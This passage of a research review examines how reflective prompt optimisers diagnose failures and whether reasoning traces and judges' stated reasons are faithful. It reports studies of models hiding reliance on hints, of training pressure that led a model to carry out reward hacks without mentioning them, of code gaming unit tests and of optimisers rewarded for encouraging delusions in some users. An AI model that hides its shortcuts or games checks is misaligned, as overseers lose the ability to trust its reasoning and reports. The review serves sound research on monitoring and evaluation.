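Liu and colleagues cite the minimal prompt as evidence that VISTA's gains aren't specific to the field-order defect. This prompt specifies a fixed answer format and has no field for a solution, so its fields can't be in the wrong order. GEPA's score stayed near 21 per cent. Its edits added instructions to solve the problem step by step but output only the number, which left no room for working.

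According to its log, VISTA again selected the field-order hypothesis from its list. The label was wrong, because there were no fields to reorder, but the rewrite added a solution field before the answer, and validation accuracy rose from 26 to 76 per cent. Both of VISTA's large improvements came from this hypothesis.

### What an acceptance test proves

An acceptance test can show that an edit helped on some examples, but not that the reason given for the edit is true, as the Web of Lies puzzles showed.

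Recording a label with each edit doesn't remove this problem. In one VISTA run, an edit labelled as a fix for unclear task instructions added advice on relative speed and on fitting boats into a limited space. Someone reading the tree would conclude that unclear instructions had been the problem, although the new text was mostly help with maths.

A failed test doesn't refute a diagnosis either. Starting from the minimal prompt, the first rewrite for the field-order hypothesis got two fewer questions right than the original. The next round's rewrite for the same hypothesis got six more right. *EVISKILL* (2026), which optimises written advice for agents, reports similar cases in ScienceWorld. A language model revised 54 edits using the results of an initial test, and 49 of them then passed.

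On a small number of examples, a pass is weak evidence even that the edit helps. The 34 per cent chance that a useless edit passes GEPA's three-question test comes from counting the $2^6 = 64$ equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. The old and new prompts tie in 20 of them, and the new prompt wins in half of the remaining 44:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{20}{64}\right) = \frac{22}{64} \approx 0.34.$$

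If the optimiser tests three useless edits against the same run of the old prompt, at least one passes 58 per cent of the time. This is lower than the 72 per cent expected from independent comparisons because all three edits are compared with the same old score. If the old prompt got all three questions right in that run, none of the edits can beat it.

With VISTA's eight questions, the two figures rise to 40 and 65 per cent. The larger batch makes a lucky pass more likely because ties are rarer. Its advantage is that the optimiser can demand a bigger margin. If $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers that the old and new prompts get right out of $n$, a useless edit gains at least $m$ with probability

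$$P(Y-X\ge m)=\sum_{j=n+m}^{2n}\binom{2n}{j}\frac{1}{2^{2n}}.$$

If an edit has no effect and each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of gaining at least two correct answers on eight questions is 23 per cent. The chance is 11 per cent for at least three and 0.2 per cent for at least six. The gain of six for the field-order hypothesis was therefore strong evidence that the edit helped, but most of the other winning edits in VISTA's logs gained only one to three.

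The 34 per cent figure assumes that each prompt has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, which isn't true of all real questions. If both prompts have a 90 per cent chance, a useless edit passes the three-question test 20 per cent of the time. It passes even less often if the model gives the same answer on every run.

VISTA's third round shows that a small batch can greatly understate the difference between two rewrites. On a batch of eight questions, the rewrite that swapped the fields gained two correct answers, and a rewrite meant to fix a supposed reasoning fault gained one. On the 50 validation questions, the first scored 86 per cent and the second 34 per cent.

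Some newer acceptance tests account for luck. *SAGE* (2026) considers only the examples where the old and new versions get different results. In the simplest case, a useless edit is as likely to repair such an example as to break it. The plumbing firm's edit repaired five messages and broke one. A useless edit would have a $7/64$ chance, or about 11 per cent, of repairing at least five out of six. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, the firm would reject the edit. *HERO* (2026) also compares results example by example and accepts an edit only if the average gain exceeds a set margin.

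Trying many edits requires a stricter standard for accepting the best one. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared 36 prompts for classifying online comments. The best one raised the score by 0.019, which is less than the 0.027 that the best of 36 equally good prompts would gain on average by chance.

### Predicting which examples will change

A stricter acceptance test gives better evidence that an edit works, but testing the diagnosis requires a prediction that could prove the diagnosis wrong. If the plumbing firm's model lacks a definition of "urgent", adding one should change its answers to borderline messages. It shouldn't fix answers that were marked wrong only because the model gave the correct judgement in a full sentence. If those are the answers that improve, the diagnosis is probably wrong, even if the score rises a lot.

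In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), the optimiser writes such predictions down. With each set of edits to an agent's harness, it records the supposed root cause, the tasks the edits should fix and any they might break. The next round checks the list, but only for the whole set of edits at once. The overall score decides whether the edits stay, so they can be kept even if their predictions fail.

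*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counted how often predictions like these came true. Its optimiser edits the harness of an agent that fixes software bugs, and names the failing tasks each edit should fix. Across 18 searches, only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next training run.

Even that may overstate the diagnoses' accuracy, because some failing tasks pass on a second attempt with no edit. Half of the changes in validation results disappeared when Wang and colleagues reran the tasks. A fair assessment would compare the failing tasks that the optimiser predicted the edit would fix with the other failing tasks.

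The edits also broke almost as many validation tasks as they fixed (134 against 148, counting only changes that held up on the rerun). A good prediction should therefore cover both the tasks an edit will fix and the tasks it will break. In VERSE, the optimiser can run a draft before submitting it, on tasks the draft is meant to fix and on tasks that already pass.

### Comparing with repairs that use no diagnosis

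An edit can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, so it needs a control, such as the blind rewriting in Zhou and Cheng's study. The control needs the same acceptance test as the edit, since Melcer and colleagues found that blind rewriting without such a test did not significantly improve on the starting prompt.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, ran controls of this kind on teams of language-model agents doing web tasks. They collected 536 failed runs from three systems. Some of their methods restart the task. Others replay the recorded run up to a chosen step, give the agents a new instruction there and let them continue, so everything before that step stays the same.

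| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31 |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73 |
| Start again with a critic's comments | Up to 3 | 3.73 |
| Start again after self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.29 |
| Start again with no feedback | Up to 3 | 6.90 |
| Intervene at a step with suspicious symptoms | 1 | 20.15 |

Restarting with written criticism repaired fewer failures than restarting without it. If Luan and colleagues had tested only restarts with criticism, the 20 successes might have looked like evidence that the criticism was right.

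Intervening at a suspicious step worked much better than intervening at a random one, so the chance to continue from the middle of a run doesn't explain the result. A language model and a set of fixed rules detected symptoms such as repeated actions or a broken constraint, and the new instruction addressed the symptom. But the method chose both the step and the instruction, and Luan and colleagues did not test these separately. The symptom may also not be the root cause.

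Agents' results vary so much that a single success proves very little. One study repeated each of 54 successful runs three times without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

A failed task can also pass on a later run while the fault remains. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they couldn't get the weather records from the web pages. On a plain rerun they still couldn't get the records, but they answered 30 per cent and the scorer accepted it. They admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

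### Undoing the edit and changing one step

If an edit fixed a failure for the stated reason, undoing it should bring the failure back. This test is an ablation of the final prompt, and its result can differ from that of the original acceptance test because later edits may have made the earlier one unnecessary.

If the field-order diagnosis is right, moving the answer back to the top of VISTA's final prompt should undo most of the gain. The order should also matter much less when the model can reason before it fills in the fields. Turning on Qwen's thinking mode would test that.

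VERSE applies the same idea to a failed run with two tools. The replay tool repeats the recorded steps to check that the failure happens again. The perturbation tool then removes or replaces one suspected step and replays the rest. If the run still fails in the same way, that step was probably not the cause.

Failed runs can be long, so the program first looks for a small set of steps that still produces the error. In Wang and colleagues' replay study, this reduced the median failed run from 129 steps to eight. A language model that only read the runs did much worse at finding faults the researchers had planted, naming the faulty step or one next to it 57.3 per cent of the time.

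A theorem in the paper explains why rereading the same run has limits. Suppose a tool call failed because of either a timeout or a wrong argument, with probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and each cause needs a different repair. Let $\beta_0$ measure how far the existing evidence fits both causes. It is 1 if the evidence is equally likely under either and 0 if it settles the question. Without new evidence, even the best possible decision rule chooses the wrong repair with probability of at least

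$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\beta_0^2.$$

With equally likely causes and $\beta_0 = 0.8$, that is 16 per cent, however many times the optimiser rereads the run. New checks can do better. If check $j$ has an overlap of at most $\rho_j$, defined in the same way as $\beta_0$, the smallest achievable error after $n$ checks is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_0\prod_{j=1}^{n}\rho_j.$$

Three checks with an overlap of 0.5 each reduce the error rate to 5 per cent. The rate will be higher if the optimiser misreads the results.

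The evidence for these checks is mixed. Wang and colleagues added the full VERSE system to four existing optimisers, and test accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.6 and 10.3 points. But VERSE also lets the optimiser rewrite its own instructions and tools. In an ablation without that feature, removing the verification tools lowered accuracy only from 37.96 to 37.65 per cent, while removing the components for finding causes lowered it to 35.80. Each result comes from one search, and the optimiser in the ablation had stopped using the verification tools after its first nine tests all gave unfavourable results for its drafts.

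Intervening on a run doesn't always show whether a diagnosis is correct. *DoVer* (2025) tests hypotheses about failures in multi-agent systems by changing an instruction or plan at the suspected point of failure. It could confirm or refute between 30 and 60 per cent of them, depending on task difficulty. If a run still fails after the change, the diagnosis may still be right and the change a poor remedy.

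### Repeating the test on fresh examples

An edit can pass GEPA's or VISTA's first test by fitting the few questions that led to it too closely.

The effect appeared large in one experiment, in which Mitra and Mahmud ran an early version of their optimiser on the hearsay task. With the 64 test questions held out, correct answers rose from 44 to 47. When they gave the optimiser the same questions as feedback, correct answers rose from 44 to 61. This was a single run, but the difference between gains of 3 and 17 is hard to explain by chance.

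New examples can also test the diagnosis if the experimenter chooses them for that purpose. The plumbing firm could collect 50 new borderline messages and 50 obvious ones, then check whether adding a definition helps mainly with the borderline ones. A random new sample would show only whether the average gain also occurs on new messages.

### Naming faults and assigning blame

Some optimisers make their diagnoses more specific without testing them. *Spatial Message Passing in Language Space for Pathology Image Interpretation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SLMP, a system for finding tumours in tissue images. It divides an image into tiles, has a language model describe each one, and then revises each description based on its neighbours. TextGrad improves the prompt used for these revisions.

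When a result is wrong, SLMP's reflector first decides whether to blame a difficult image or the prompt. It sorts errors in the prompt into three kinds, each with its own remedy:

- For a mistaken rule, it writes a bolder rule.
- For ambiguous wording, it rewords the instruction.
- For a rare case that the prompt doesn't cover, it adds specific pathology terms.

Allowing for difficult images improves on methods like ProTeGi, which diagnose only faults in the prompt. Accuracy on a sample of eight lymph-node regions also rose, from 69.8 per cent with the initial prompt to 81.2 per cent with the optimised one.

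Yang and colleagues tested whether a tile's neighbours provide useful information by replacing them with random tiles from the same region. Accuracy on another sample of eight lymph-node regions fell from 78.3 to 62.5 per cent. The fault categories had no such control. A similar test could assign the categories at random, apply the matching remedies and check whether the final prompt is worse.

In a multi-agent system, a diagnosis also has to say which agent was at fault and when. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, use a language model as a judge for this. Agents with different roles, such as planner and solver, discuss a problem over several rounds, and a summary of each round goes into the next. The judge gives role $i$'s message in round $t$ a score $q_{i,t}$ for its quality and a score $p_{i,t}$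 for its contribution to the group. The credit for a role over $R$ rounds is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\left[\lambda q_{i,t} + (1-\lambda)p_{i,t}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The optimiser rewrites the prompts of the roles with the least credit. It then does the same for the prompts that produce the summaries, using a separate score for each round.

This concentrates the edits on a few prompts, and Li and colleagues report better results with fewer calls to the model. But the credit is an opinion about how good a message looks. A polished message may mislead all the other agents, and a clumsy one may do no harm because they ignore it. Measuring a message's effect would require replacing it, rerunning the later rounds several times and comparing the results, as in the intervention experiments.

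### Testing hypotheses with new actions

The most direct tests of diagnoses come from studies of agents that must learn how their environment works. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, studied agents that use office software with hidden rules. For example, assigning a laptop to an employee may also change the laptop's priority without any notification. A later action that looked safe can then break company policy.

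The WorldAbduct method reads failed runs and proposes hidden rules that could explain them. For each rule, a separate agent gets a fresh copy of the software and up to 50 actions to test it. The agent can accept the rule, revise it or leave it unresolved. The harness stores only the rules that the new evidence supports.

In one case, the feedback suggested that the software automatically raised the cost of assets worth more than \$10,000. The agent created cheaper assets and found that their costs changed too. It concluded that the software changed the cost whenever someone created an asset, and a further test showed that a later correction stayed in place. Both explanations fitted the original run, so rereading it could not have ruled out the threshold.

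Across four target models, the agent ran 64 such checks, each taking 13 to 19 actions on average. It accepted 50 hypotheses as they stood and eight after revision, and left six unresolved. The researchers then compared the 54 stored facts with the software's actual rules and judged 49 fully correct and five partly correct, with some conditions missing.

Few other studies in this field can check a diagnosis against the truth. The result shows that language models can find real causes when they can experiment. The checks may not account for most of the accuracy, though, since the agent accepted 78 per cent of the hypotheses unchanged. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the target model, skipping the checks left the completion rate at 80 per cent but lowered the share of runs that followed company policy from 95 to 85 per cent, a difference of only two runs across the 20 test tasks.

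A prompt optimiser could test its diagnoses in much the same way, by trying small changes to the prompt that would give different results under rival explanations. The main difficulty is that a language model, unlike office software, may answer the same question differently on each run, so each comparison would need many more repeats.

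## Whether reasoning traces and judges' reasons are faithful

A reflector can read a trace correctly and still write a false diagnosis, because the trace may not show how the target model reached its answer. For example, GEPA's reflector wrongly attributed the errors to arithmetic when the GSM8K prompt put the answer before the working.

In that case, the problem was visible from the order of the text. Usually the written reasoning, or chain of thought, comes before the answer, and readers can't tell from it whether the answer depended on it. Researchers test this by planting a hint in the input that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

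### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model answers D the first time and B the second, the hint probably caused the switch. If the model's reasoning then supports B on scientific grounds and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that decided the answer.

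Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that a suggested answer could change a language model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

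In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the written hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The other 3,115 changed answers, for which Claude found no such acknowledgement, make up about 10 per cent of all runs with a written hint.

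Young's second method searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models. The table compares the two methods.

| What the hint said | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
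| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The results from the keyword method and Claude Sonnet 4 differ most for the hint that cites a professor's opinion. The keyword method counts any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. The reasoning apparently mentioned the professor almost every time but often didn't present the opinion as a reason for the answer. A reflector that reads a passing mention of a professor, followed by a page of mistaken chemistry, will probably attribute the wrong answer to the chemistry rather than the hint.

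It also matters whether the reflector reads the reasoning text or the final reply. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent.

Many companies now publish only a summary of their models' reasoning. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, replicates Anthropic's study on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All thirty still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned it. But Redwood could see only summaries for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, and these summaries may have left out some mentions of the hints. An optimiser that targets one of these models has the same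 limitation, because its reflector also sees only the summary.

All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after Redwood dropped the questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. An earlier study that Young describes found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles and under 2 per cent of helpful ones. This is mildly encouraging for reflective optimisers because they learn mostly from failures, although ordinary failures don't come from planted hints.

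The exact rates are not very reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's, which used more explicit hints. Redwood got a much higher figure than Anthropic when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, but a figure close to Anthropic's when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts. Nobody has a set of correct labels to show which judge is right.

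Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, probably because of a bias towards "yes". The rate was as high as 13 per cent for one production model, but only 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. These rates are much lower than those from hint tests because they measure how often models contradict themselves across all the pairs of questions, whereas hint tests consider only answers that a hint changed and measure how often the reasoning fails to mention the hint.

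### Hints that arrive through a tool

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared hints from these two sources in an evaluation called FACE-Eval. In one scenario, a model gives its view on a county board's vote about resettling refugees. The same text, placed in either the user's message or a tool result, reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative.

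They counted how often the answer followed the user's preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often the reasoning behind such answers recorded a decision to follow it (the verbalised commitment rate, VCR). The share of runs in which the model followed the preference without saying so is then

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR}).$$

Suppose half the answers follow the preference. If the reasoning discloses this in 80 per cent of those cases, 10 per cent of all answers follow the preference without disclosing it. If the reasoning discloses it in only 30 per cent of those cases, the figure is 35 per cent.

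All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool. The gap in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Their reasoning also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. These omissions are most common in work on agents, where reflective optimisers rely most heavily on traces.

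Changing the prompt did not reliably make the reasoning more complete. An instruction to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven of the 15 models. On Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption increased for user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

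Hint tests can only reveal whether a model leaves out something the experimenter planted. The other kind of test measures whether the written steps influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then had the models answer from the altered text. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task. If a model gives the same wrong answer without the second half of its reasoning, a mistake that a reflector finds in that half probably didn't cause the error.

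The results of editing a model's reasoning can depend on where the answer appears in the text. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the total is 12" and an experimenter changes the 12 to 15. If the model then answers 15, it may just have copied the last number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models follow an explicit answer in the text over their own correct calculation, and that changing the format of the reasoning changes which steps seem to matter.

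*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tried to identify reasoning steps that contribute nothing. In 1,733 cases, corrupting such a step changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while corrupting a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The exception was PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark whose steps depend closely on one another, where corrupting the steps identified as contributing nothing lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Because corrupting even a random step had little effect on average, an error in one step of a failed run is often not why it failed.

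Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step without altering any text. They stopped a model's reasoning just before the step and let it continue 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. If $V$ is the chance of reaching the original answer from before step $a$, and $Q$ is the chance from after it, the step's advantage is

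$$A = Q - V.$$

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two remarks look equally important in the text. After the first, it proposed checking how it had set up the problem, which made no difference to the chance of reaching its final, correct answer. After the second, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and that chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. With 50 continuations for each estimate, the 42-point rise has a standard error of about 8 points.

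Du and colleagues then asked language models to identify the important steps by reading, which is close to a reflector's job. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allows. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers, but on solutions with correct answers it recovered only a small part of the available information.

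One reason may be that a wrong answer usually forms during the reasoning. The model was likely to reach its eventual wrong answer from the first step onwards in only 1 to 3 per cent of wrong solutions, or 12.4 per cent with thinking mode on. Without thinking mode, stating the final answer was the step that most often made a difference in a wrong solution. A reflector that looks for the mistake in earlier steps may therefore be searching the wrong steps.

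Advantage compares a step with what the model would otherwise have written, so a necessary step that the model always takes scores zero. It is therefore a good measure of where one run departed from the others, but not of which steps the solution needs. Scoring a trace of 100 steps also takes about 5,000 continuations, far more than GEPA's smallest full budget.

A model can also reach a correct answer after writing invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school maths problems with valid solutions and checked each step the models wrote. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Models trained on solutions that belonged to other problems still answered 82 per cent of problems of a familiar kind correctly, although none of their traces were valid. The paper notes that useful reasoning may have occurred inside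 the model, and that its experiments don't measure faithfulness. But the results raise a problem for methods like ContraPrompt, which turn the reasoning in a successful attempt into a rule, because the rule may describe steps that had nothing to do with the success.

### Penalising what the reasoning says

Training can make reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task as intended, in a training run that had put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

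Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking rose by 26 per cent over the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, those not mentioned in the model's output would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought that hacking was disappearing.

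This was a small run and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run that hid the reasoning from the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. The comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. If training penalises a model when its reasoning mentions a hack, the model can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by not writing about it, and training reinforces whichever works.

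Rewarding models for faithfulness can make their reasoning less useful to a reader. *CRoS* (2026) describes models trained to write reasoning so that cutting part of it would change the answer. With two rewards of this kind, the models did better on the test of faithfulness by writing shorter, less informative reasoning. Their reasoning averaged 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when the reward depended only on the answer. The share of informative steps was 41 and 31 per cent, compared with 52 per cent.

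All of these experiments changed the model's weights. A prompt optimiser doesn't, but it could create a similar pressure if its score depended on the reasoning. Suppose a judge gives a lower score to any run in which the model says it is guessing. Adding an instruction to write only confident, complete steps could then pass the acceptance test even if the target model guesses as often as before. One of RLPE's prompts included an instruction not to write "I guess" or "probably". RLPE's reward depended only on correct answers, but an instruction like that also removes the words that would show a reflector where the model was unsure.

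No one seems to have tested this directly by running a prompt optimiser with and without a penalty on the reasoning and counting the silent shortcuts under each final prompt. The nearest evidence comes from *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, which compared GEPA with reinforcement learning. Both were rewarded for encouraging delusions only in users who trusted AI uncritically. After reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning rarely explained why it contradicted some users and not others. GEPA can't store a strategy in the weights, so according to the paper, the strategy should appear in the prompt in plain English, where a person can read it and delete it.

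That is an advantage of prompt optimisation, but the rewards in this study depended on behaviour, not on the content of the reasoning. An instruction can keep shortcuts out of the traces even if it doesn't mention them. For example, "Keep your reasoning concise" looks harmless, and someone reading the prompt might not guess what it had removed.

Target models may also be bad at following such instructions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that leading models had little ability to control what they write in their reasoning, which limits how much a prompt edit can hide. This limit may not apply to every model, since Cheng reports much stronger control in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before a benchmark for it existed.

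### Whether judges' reasons explain their verdicts

When no program can score the output, optimisers often use a language model as the judge and pass its comments to the reflector. Experimenters can test these comments much as they test reasoning traces, by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the verdict and the stated reasons change.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of responses and asked for the better one, with a short reason. A label said that one response was from 1950 and the other from 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the responses unchanged. The shift in verdicts is

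$$P(\text{first response wins} \mid \text{first is labelled 2025}) - P(\text{first response wins} \mid \text{first is labelled 1950}).$$

A judge that ignores the labels has a shift of zero. The table gives the shift for 100 pairs of creative writing and how often the reasons mentioned the date. The last column gives how often they mentioned it for 100 pairs of factual answers.

| Judge | Shift, creative writing (points) | Reasons mentioning the date, creative writing (%) | Reasons mentioning the date, factual answers (%) |
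|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 46 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdict must have changed on at least 71 of the 100 pairs, yet its reasons never mentioned the date. On factual answers, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date about half the time but were still biased by it, with shifts of 37 and 32 points.

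Labels about who wrote a response had smaller effects. On factual answers, three of the judges shifted by only 6 or 7 points. If ten verdicts out of 100 changed, a shift of 6 points would have a standard error of about 3, so these results are much less certain than the results for date labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini, also found shifts for both kinds of label and no mention of either in the judges' reasons.

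These judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be less biased. Few real outputs are labelled with their date, but all of them have irrelevant features, such as length, that can also bias a judge. Marioriyad and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which judges preferred longer responses regardless of quality.

A judge's reasons can be wrong even when the verdict is stable. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the texts fixed and comparing the judge's ranking and explanation across true labels, switched labels, placebo labels, no labels, and labels shown only afterwards. If the explanation changes to suit the label while the ranking stays the same, at least part of the explanation does not describe how the judge reached its ranking.

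### When a judge's reasons become feedback

Suppose the plumbing firm also uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10. The judge favours long replies, but in its comments it criticises the short ones for lacking empathy. The reflector reads the comments and adds an instruction to show understanding of the customer's problem. The replies get longer, the average score rises from 6.1 to 6.8, and the edit passes the acceptance test. The log now records a lack of empathy as the fault, although any extra sentence might have raised the score as much.

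The judge's comment gave the reflector a false reason, and its score then seemed to confirm that reason. With a trustworthy scorer, the acceptance test would at least have shown whether the edit helped customers. Here the test has the same bias as the feedback, so repeating it on fresh messages would give the same misleading result.

The firm could check by adding a neutral sentence to the old replies and having the judge score them again. If that raises the average to 6.8 as well, length explains the gain. The check takes little compute because the target model doesn't have to write anything new. Comparing the judge's verdicts with labelled examples, as Meituan did for ATLAS, would also help detect a preference for length, but it wouldn't show whether the comments give the real reasons for the verdicts.

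Comments can also be wrong about the task itself, as when the critic made a false claim about a Web of Lies puzzle. And someone may falsify the feedback on purpose. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that prompt optimisers were much more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to manipulated queries.

### What an incomplete trace can still show

Traces can still be useful, because they combine the model's account of its reasoning with records made by the surrounding program. If an agent searches for the population of a parish when the question is about the whole region, the program accurately logs the query and the results, whatever the model wrote about its plans. Such records can explain the large gains that some harness optimisers got from full traces, even if the reasoning in those traces was unfaithful.

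A reasoning trace can show that the model misread its input. If a question gives a distance in miles and the model writes "the distance is 5 km", the reflector can find the mistake by comparing the trace with the question. It can then suggest an instruction about units without knowing what happened inside the model. A separate experiment can determine whether the mistake caused the wrong answer.

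Reasoning is also more likely to affect the answer when a task is difficult. Du and colleagues found that almost every solution to the hardest competition problems had at least one step that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer, and that such solutions were less common for easier problems. They also cite earlier work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that a monitor catches more reward hacking when it reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. A reflector needs more from the reasoning than a monitor does, because it has to find the particular cause of a failure, while a monitor is useful if the reasoning reveals misbehaviour often enough.

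Feedback from a program avoids part of the problem. A compiler reports an undefined variable because the variable is undefined, and its message can't leave out something that influenced it, as a judge's comment can. The same is true of a failed unit test and of the code that lists the documents GEPA's question-answering system has not yet found.

Code can also replace some of the reasoning. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young describes, the model translates a question into code and a computer runs it to get the answer. For two bags of three apples, the model would write `2 * 3` and the computer would return 6. Because the code produces the answer, a wrong answer must come from a fault in the code. The model's reasons for writing that code can still be unfaithful, and the method doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as drafting a reply to a customer.

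Program-generated feedback is only as reliable as the check that produces it. If a model writes code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, the feedback will show that every test passed. PlanBench's original scorer accepted needlessly long plans because its rules allowed them, and the optimisers learned to produce such plans.

An accurate error message also leaves most of the diagnosis to the reflector. The compiler can identify the undefined variable and its line, but not what to change in the prompt. The target model may have omitted a definition because the prompt asked for very short code or contained too many other rules. The error message is the same in both cases, but the fix is to remove the length limit in the first and shorten the list of rules in the second.
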